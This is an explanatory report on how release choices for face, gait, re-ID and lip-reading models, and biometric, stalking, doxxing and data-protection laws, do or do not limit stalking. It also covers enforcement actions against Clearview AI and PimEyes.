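Developers can publish a model's weights openly, attach a license that bans commercial use, give access only to approved applicants, or keep the model on their own servers and screen customers. The table compares whether and how each option can limit misuse.

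| Release choice | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing once someone has a copy | Use on any footage the person can get |
| Non-commercial license | Open sale by a company that fears a lawsuit | Private use by a stalker |
| Access by application | Direct downloads by people without a suitable reason | Copying by approved users |
| Hosted service with screening | Use by people who fail the screening, and further use by a customer the company cuts off | Misuse by an approved customer's staff, or use of a rival product |

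A non-commercial license is badly suited to preventing stalking, because a man who searches for his ex-wife has no commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues note that Duke's ban on commercial use also left governments free to use the data. A research-only license would forbid a stalker's search, but the developer would probably never learn that the search took place.

People who build on a dataset also tend to drop its license restrictions. MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories with models trained on it, 3 kept that restriction and 18 released their models under licenses that allowed commercial use. Peng and colleagues found an online discussion in which one person wrote that nearly everyone assumes dataset licenses don't apply to models trained on the data, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". They call this part of their evidence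 preliminary and anecdotal.

Dataset creators could use the Montreal Data License to set terms for trained models as well as for the data. Clear terms influence some researchers. *CoGenAV* (2025) mainly used LRS2 instead of the larger LRS3 because of LRS2's "standard academic licensing". But people planning to stalk someone are unlikely to care about a license.

Application forms can keep out more people. Researchers who want the LRW-1000 lip-reading recordings must sign an agreement with VIPL, a Chinese research group, and may use them only for research. A private individual would have to invent a research project or find someone willing to share a copy. But requiring only that applicants do research might not have kept the Duke footage from military academies, which also do research. And if an approved group publishes a model trained on the recordings, anyone can use the model without applying.

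### Microsoft's limits on its face service

A hosted service gives the developer more control than an open release does, because customers send images to the service and never receive the model. In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before they could use face recognition in its cloud services. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023, to get approval.

Microsoft also withdrew features meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face, though it planned to keep using them in accessibility apps such as Seeing AI. Customers could still detect faces in pictures without applying for access. That distinction seems sensible, since software that blurs faces has to find them but doesn't have to identify them.

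Microsoft offers facial recognition only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and only for approved purposes. It may later ask them to reconfirm their details. According to Microsoft's guidance, applicants usually wait five to ten business days for an answer, and recognizing celebrities also requires approval. Access was still limited in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*

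Microsoft bans American police departments from using the service. It announced the ban in June 2020, and in June 2026 it still required customers to agree to the ban during setup. This should keep a police officer from using the service through his department to look up a woman he has met, but his department may have Clearview, and he can pay for PimEyes himself.

An ordinary stalker would struggle to pass Microsoft's screening, but a security guard at an approved company wouldn't need to, because Microsoft vets the company and its stated purpose rather than every search. The guard could add a photo of his former girlfriend to the company's gallery, much as Verkada employees misused their employer's cameras.

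Microsoft's announcement and access policy don't give the number of applicants rejected or customers cut off, so it is hard to judge how much misuse the screening has prevented. Keeping a model on a company's servers helps only if the company is selective about who can use it. PimEyes also runs on its company's servers, but anyone who pays can search for a stranger.

### The case for openness

Open release lets people outside a company look for problems. Researchers have used images from the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M dataset to build new datasets for testing whether face recognition treats groups differently, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used a derived copy of MS-Celeb-1M to study how being in the training data affects a person's chance of being identified. Security researchers can also test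 how easily a published model makes mistakes or how well a disguise defeats it.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a very large collection of images and text, argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backward because it does little to fix the underlying problems. But the paper favors a stricter license to discourage use outside research.

Some of this work doesn't require a full public release. Companies submit algorithms to NIST, which measures how their accuracy differs between groups of people without publishing the models. Approved researchers could get access to sensitive footage in a similar way. But the company or dataset owner then has some say over who can investigate it, and may turn away its harshest critics.

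Accessibility is another reason for openness. A small developer could adapt an open lip-reading model for people who have lost their voice, without paying a large company or asking its permission. Seeing AI shows that a company can provide accessibility features without offering them to every customer, but users depend on the company to keep providing them.

### How much risk a release adds

The most relevant argument for open release is that it adds little risk, because stalkers lack footage rather than software. The documented cases support this. Police officers who stalked women with plate readers already had logins to camera networks, and there is no well-documented case of a stalker following someone with a downloaded re-ID or gait model. But a search with a downloaded model would leave no company log, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that this never happens. No study appears to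 have measured how much open release adds to stalking.

Those who favor restriction have much better evidence that release is hard to undo. *Data and its (dis)contents* calls it "nearly impossible" for researchers to keep control of an openly released dataset, and the Duke and Microsoft datasets support this. Cameras are also spreading, including Flock's roadside network and Meta's glasses. A model that is nearly useless to a private stalker today could become useful in a few years if he can then buy footage or search shared cameras.

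Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the 3.4 million Americans stalked in 2019, or 340 people, had a stalker with enough footage to make a re-ID model useful. If access to footage became ten times as common, the number would rise to 3,400, even if nobody released another model. These shares are invented, but they show why a developer should consider how people could use a model years after its release.

Researchers could reasonably publish many re-identification (re-ID) models while sharing datasets of named faces only with approved applicants. A re-ID model can't name anyone, and it can't find anyone without footage. A large collection of faces labeled with names, such as MS-Celeb-1M, is more dangerous because it can serve as a gallery for identifying the people in it. Researchers should decide which files to restrict before anyone downloads them.

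## What biometric and stalking laws reach

Stalking laws punish repeated behavior toward a victim, while biometric laws mostly regulate companies. So a man who uses a face search engine once to learn a stranger's name may break neither, even if the company that ran the search broke the law. European regulators have fined Clearview AI roughly €100 million for collecting images of people's faces, but the company had paid none of it by April 2025. A lawsuit in Illinois probably did more for potential stalking victims, because it ended Clearview's sales to private customers.

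### Stalking statutes in the United States and England

Under the US federal statute, reproduced in WomensLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Stalking*, a stalker must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or intend to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. Congress added the surveillance provision in 2006, according to the history notes on govinfo. A stalker who acts online must also engage in a "course of conduct", which federal law defines as a pattern of two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose.

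His conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it must cause substantial emotional distress or be conduct that "would be reasonably expected to cause" it. A man who secretly searches for his ex-wife on a camera network could therefore still be guilty even if she never noticed. But he could argue that he expected the searches to stay secret and so expected nobody to be upset. Prosecutors would also have to prove that he wanted to harass or intimidate her, not just that he was jealous or curious.

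In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires conduct on at least two occasions, and lists watching or spying on a person as an example of stalking. Prosecutors only have to prove that the stalker ought to have known he was harassing the victim, not that he meant to, so English law is easier to use against an obsessed man who sincerely thinks he is harmless. A more serious offense covers stalking that causes fear of violence, or distress that seriously disrupts the victim's daily life. But English law is hard to use when the victim doesn't know about the stalking. The single offense that the Home Office is planning would address that problem.

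Germany's justice ministry has drafted tougher penalties for tracking people with GPS devices without permission, according to the DSK, the conference of German data protection authorities. A rule about GPS trackers would not protect a woman whose stalker uses camera footage to find her.

### A single secret search

If a man photographs a woman on a train, learns her name at home using a face search engine and does nothing more, he has probably not committed stalking in either country. A prosecutor might count the photograph and the search as two acts, but would still need evidence of his intent and of likely distress.

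If he then waits outside her office and sends her messages, the search becomes evidence of how the stalking began, but by then he already knows where she works.

Lawmakers have reasons not to ban every secret search. A woman might check that the man she is about to meet is using his own photos, or a tenant might look up a suspicious landlord. The Dutch doxxing law, in force since January 2024, is narrower than a ban. It prohibits obtaining or publishing someone's personal data to frighten or seriously harass them, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A single search could be an offence, but prosecutors would have to prove its purpose, which is much easier if the searcher has written about it to a friend.

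### Doxxing laws

Most doxxing laws apply only once someone publishes personal information. Since January 2024, Illinois has let victims sue a person who publishes their personal details with intent to harm or harass them, if serious consequences follow. California created a similar right to sue in 2025.

These laws cover a former partner who posts a woman's new address and urges others to visit her. They are harder to apply to the makers of the TikTok videos that named strangers, who could say they only wanted to entertain. Senator Blackburn's federal bill would not help those strangers either, because it protects federal officers.

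### Lip reading under the Wiretap Act

A stalker who reads a conversation from silent video might violate the US Wiretap Act. The Act bans intercepting private speech, and defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents with a device. The words "or other" suggest that the eavesdropper doesn't have to hear anything.

There is a fairly simple argument that the law applies to machine lip reading. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a US Justice Department manual, describes an oral communication as one "uttered by a person", and a private conversation fits that description. A transcript made from lip movements reveals the conversation's contents, and a camera running recognition software is a device. The speakers must also have a justified expectation that nobody is intercepting them, so the argument is stronger for two people behind a closed window than for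 two talking loudly on a bus.

The main obstacle is *U.S. v. Koyomejian* (republished on vLex), a federal appeals court ruling from the early 1990s that the law's definitions do not cover silent video surveillance. *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies* (2025), a law review paper on the subject, still starts from that ruling.

However, the ruling concerned video used to see what people did. A court could accept that filming without sound is legal but decide that turning the video into a transcript is an interception. It might hesitate, because the same reasoning could cover a skilled lip reader with binoculars. No court appears to have ruled on machine lip reading as of December 2026. A stalker whose transcript is inaccurate might still break the law, since it also punishes attempts.

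### Illinois's consent rule

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has cost companies more than any other American biometric law. It requires private entities to get a person's informed consent before collecting a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. The act does not count photographs as identifiers. Clearview argued that this exempted face data extracted from photographs, but a federal court declined to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Cahoy in *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

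Victims can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, lists settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap.

The law also defines "private entity" to include individuals and has no general exception for personal use. A woman in Illinois could therefore try to sue a man who scanned her face with a downloaded model, even if he did it only once. She would first have to find out about the scan, and she might have no way to do so if he worked alone at home. Lawyers are also more likely to take cases against companies, which have money to pay damages.

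### European data rules and personal use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data processed to identify a person. Companies normally need the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it. The fact that anyone can see a photo online does not by itself give a company legal grounds to measure the face in it.

But the GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption lets people keep address books and sort family photos without legal advice, but it may also protect some stalkers. The EU's highest court has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2014, it held that a man's home security camera was not exempt because it also filmed a public street. It had earlier held that publishing other people's details on an open website was not exempt.

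The law therefore probably covers a former partner who records the street to watch for a woman, or who posts her address. It is less clear whether the exemption protects someone who runs one search on his own computer and tells nobody. A company that offers the search cannot rely on its customers' exemption.

### The EU ban on scraping faces

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security camera footage. The ban seems aimed at face search engines. It took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces") (Koever, 2026).

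Germany did not name an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026, when it chose the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator. By October, the regulator had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on any investigation. German users could still pay €32.90 a month for up to 75 PimEyes searches a day.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes did not weaken this ban. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes two additional bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse. Both took effect on December 2, 2026. The other bans were already in force, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

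The word "untargeted" limits what the scraping ban can do about stalking. A man who collects every picture he can find of one woman is targeting her, so the ban doesn't cover him. It could still protect her if it removed the large databases he would need to find those pictures.

### What Clearview paid and changed

The table compares the main actions against Clearview.

| Place | Action | Money | Effect on Clearview's conduct |
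|---|---|---|---|
| France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands | Fines of roughly €100 million and orders to stop or delete data | Nothing paid by April 2025 | No sign that it deleted Europeans' data as ordered |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice | Still in dispute | None required while the case continues |
| Illinois, ACLU case | Permanent injunction in 2022 | Not a fine | No private customers, and an opt-out for Illinois residents |
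| United States, class action | Settlement for a 23% stake | No payout, since a court vacated the approval in July 2026 | No new limits |

Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom, explains why the European fines against Clearview are so hard to collect. The company has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty requires American courts to enforce them. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. A Greek official said the authority had imposed the fine partly to "name and shame" Clearview and did not expect payment.

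The Dutch fine of €30.5 million came with four orders and further penalties if Clearview disobeyed them (Library of Congress, *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024). France had already imposed a second fine in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), but additional penalties do little if Clearview can ignore them all.

Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. Its former chief executive also argued that it could not delete French residents' data because a photo doesn't reveal whether someone is a French citizen. That makes it technically hard to comply with an order covering a whole country, but it doesn't prevent the company from removing people who ask and provide a photo.

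European authorities can also act against Clearview's customers and managers. The Dutch regulator warned organizations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, but if they took it up and won, the managers could face prison, particularly if they traveled to Europe. This may worry them more than a fine they don't intend to pay.

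### The British appeal

Britain is the only place in Europe where Clearview has challenged a fine in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had no power to punish the company. In October 2025, a higher tribunal overturned that decision, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and sent the case back for a ruling on the fine itself.

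Data protection law reaches a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Britain, so the main question is whether Clearview does such monitoring. Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law can reach a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

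This interpretation would be useful against face search engines generally, because a company could not escape the law by saying that it only runs a database and its customers do the watching.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Clearview denies that it monitors behavior and says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that its work for foreign governments falls outside British law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, replies that only governments can claim that protection (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

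### The Illinois injunction and the class action

Clearview once sold searches to private companies. The ACLU sued it in Illinois, and in the 2022 settlement Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. Hamilton writes that its only customers since then, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. A shop manager can no longer use his employer's access to stalk a partner, but a police officer still might.

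The separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment. If a million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, it would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million. So the two sides agreed that if the company was sold or went public, the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. A court-appointed official could also sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

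The deal gave the victims a financial interest in the success of Clearview, the company they had sued. All eight of the victims' original representatives refused to agree to it, and their lawyers replaced them. A group of states complained that the deal would not stop Clearview from using people's faces and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

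On July 13, 2026, the appeals court vacated the settlement's approval because nobody had separately represented the people who would get the least. People in Illinois would have received ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with the equity stake or the absence of an injunction, so a new settlement could leave Clearview's current business unchanged.

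### PimEyes and its changing addresses

PimEyes is more useful to an ordinary stalker than Clearview, but authorities have done less about it. The data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in May 2021 (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Gesichtserkennung*, 2021), and no fine appears to have followed.

The authority in Hamburg took more than five years to handle a complaint filed in July 2020. It concluded that PimEyes had probably acted unlawfully, but only sent an "information letter" because the company seemed to be in Dubai and did not answer questions. In that time, PimEyes also claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. Hamburg's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Gobronidze's claim that European regulators have found no violations.

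The complainant is now suing the Hamburg authority to make it act. The lawsuit was filed on April 30, 2026, according to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association that supports the case (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). noyb suggests the authority could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against its managing director. Ordering service providers to act seems the most promising option, because PimEyes sells subscriptions to Europeans and needs other companies to process their payments and keep its website running.

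Solomon reports that PimEyes told reporters it does not process biometric data and relies on "photo indexing" instead. If regulators accepted this, much of biometric law would not apply to it. But Koever describes a service that measures facial features and compares them with billions of stored faces, which is what these laws were written to control.

Someone has also sued PimEyes under BIPA in Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*. The article reports that Amazon escaped a BIPA case by arguing that it did not operate in Illinois. PimEyes could try a similar argument.

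### Walks, clothes and lips

Most of these laws protect faces better than anything else that perception models recognize.

| Law | Face | Gait | Body and clothing | Lip reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's BIPA | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear |
| GDPR's special rules on biometric data | Yes | Yes, if it can identify someone | Unclear | Probably not |
| AI Act's scraping ban | Yes | No | No | No |

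BIPA's list of identifiers covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. It excludes physical descriptions such as height and hair color, so it is a poor fit for a search like Flock's FreeForm. Lip-reading software analyzes part of the face, but it does so to learn what someone is saying. In 2024, a court dismissed a BIPA case because the plaintiff had not shown that the data could identify anyone, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*. A lip-reading company could use the same defense.

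The GDPR's definition is broader because it includes "behavioural characteristics" as well as physical ones, and a person's walk is both. Re-ID models rely partly on clothing, which is neither, but also on build and hair. Where the special rules for biometric data don't apply, footage of a recognizable person is still personal data, and so is a transcript of what the person said. A company would need a legal basis to use either, but not necessarily the person's explicit consent.

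Lawmakers could close the gap in American law by defining biometric data by what it can do instead of listing body parts. The definition would have to cover any measurement that can link a person to earlier sightings of them, because a gait match can help a stalker even without revealing a name.

### Insiders with a valid login

Someone who misuses a work database can be easier to prosecute than an outsider, because one unauthorized search may be a crime. In Britain, it is an offense to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. A police officer who looks up his former girlfriend once could be guilty even if she never finds out, though the penalty is only a fine.

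In the United States, the federal hacking law is much less useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a Georgia police sergeant who used his own login to look up a license plate for money had not broken that law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Prosecutors therefore depend heavily on state laws, which is why the gap in Idaho mattered so much.

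BIPA doesn't cover government agencies, so it wouldn't help most people whom police officers look up. But if a private security guard in Illinois added his former girlfriend's face to his employer's gallery without her consent, she might be able to sue both him and his employer.

### Free speech and police work

Clearview has argued that collecting and analyzing public photos is free speech. An Illinois judge rejected this argument in 2021 and let the ACLU's case continue, but the case settled before a higher court ruled on the question. The judge's view seems right for stalking, because people can still publish and discuss a photograph even if scanning the face in it requires consent.

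*Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, an analysis by the American watchdog group POGO, warns that a ban on all scraping would harm researchers and journalists who use scraping for other purposes. It favors limits on collecting biometric data, with a possible exception for people who search for their own intimate images. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a reporter may identify a soldier in a war video. An exception for journalism would be reasonable, but it should depend on what the person publishes, because a stalker could claim to be a journalist.

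New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, and Congress is considering a broader Online Privacy Act. Hamilton cites both as examples of a debate that legislators should resolve, because judges reviewing a settlement can only decide whether it is fair.

Law enforcement objects that removing these databases would leave crimes unsolved. The trial judge in the American class action noted that Clearview had helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. According to heise online's *Clearview*, Aleid Wolfsen, head of the Dutch regulator, accepts that facial recognition can help catch criminals but thinks police should run such systems themselves, under strict conditions, instead of buying searches from a company.

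Police could lose evidence under Wolfsen's rule, because a database of criminal suspects will not contain most victims or witnesses. But this objection does not justify selling searches to the public. The Illinois injunction closed Clearview to private customers but not to the police, and a court or regulator could stop people from using PimEyes to search for strangers without affecting police work.
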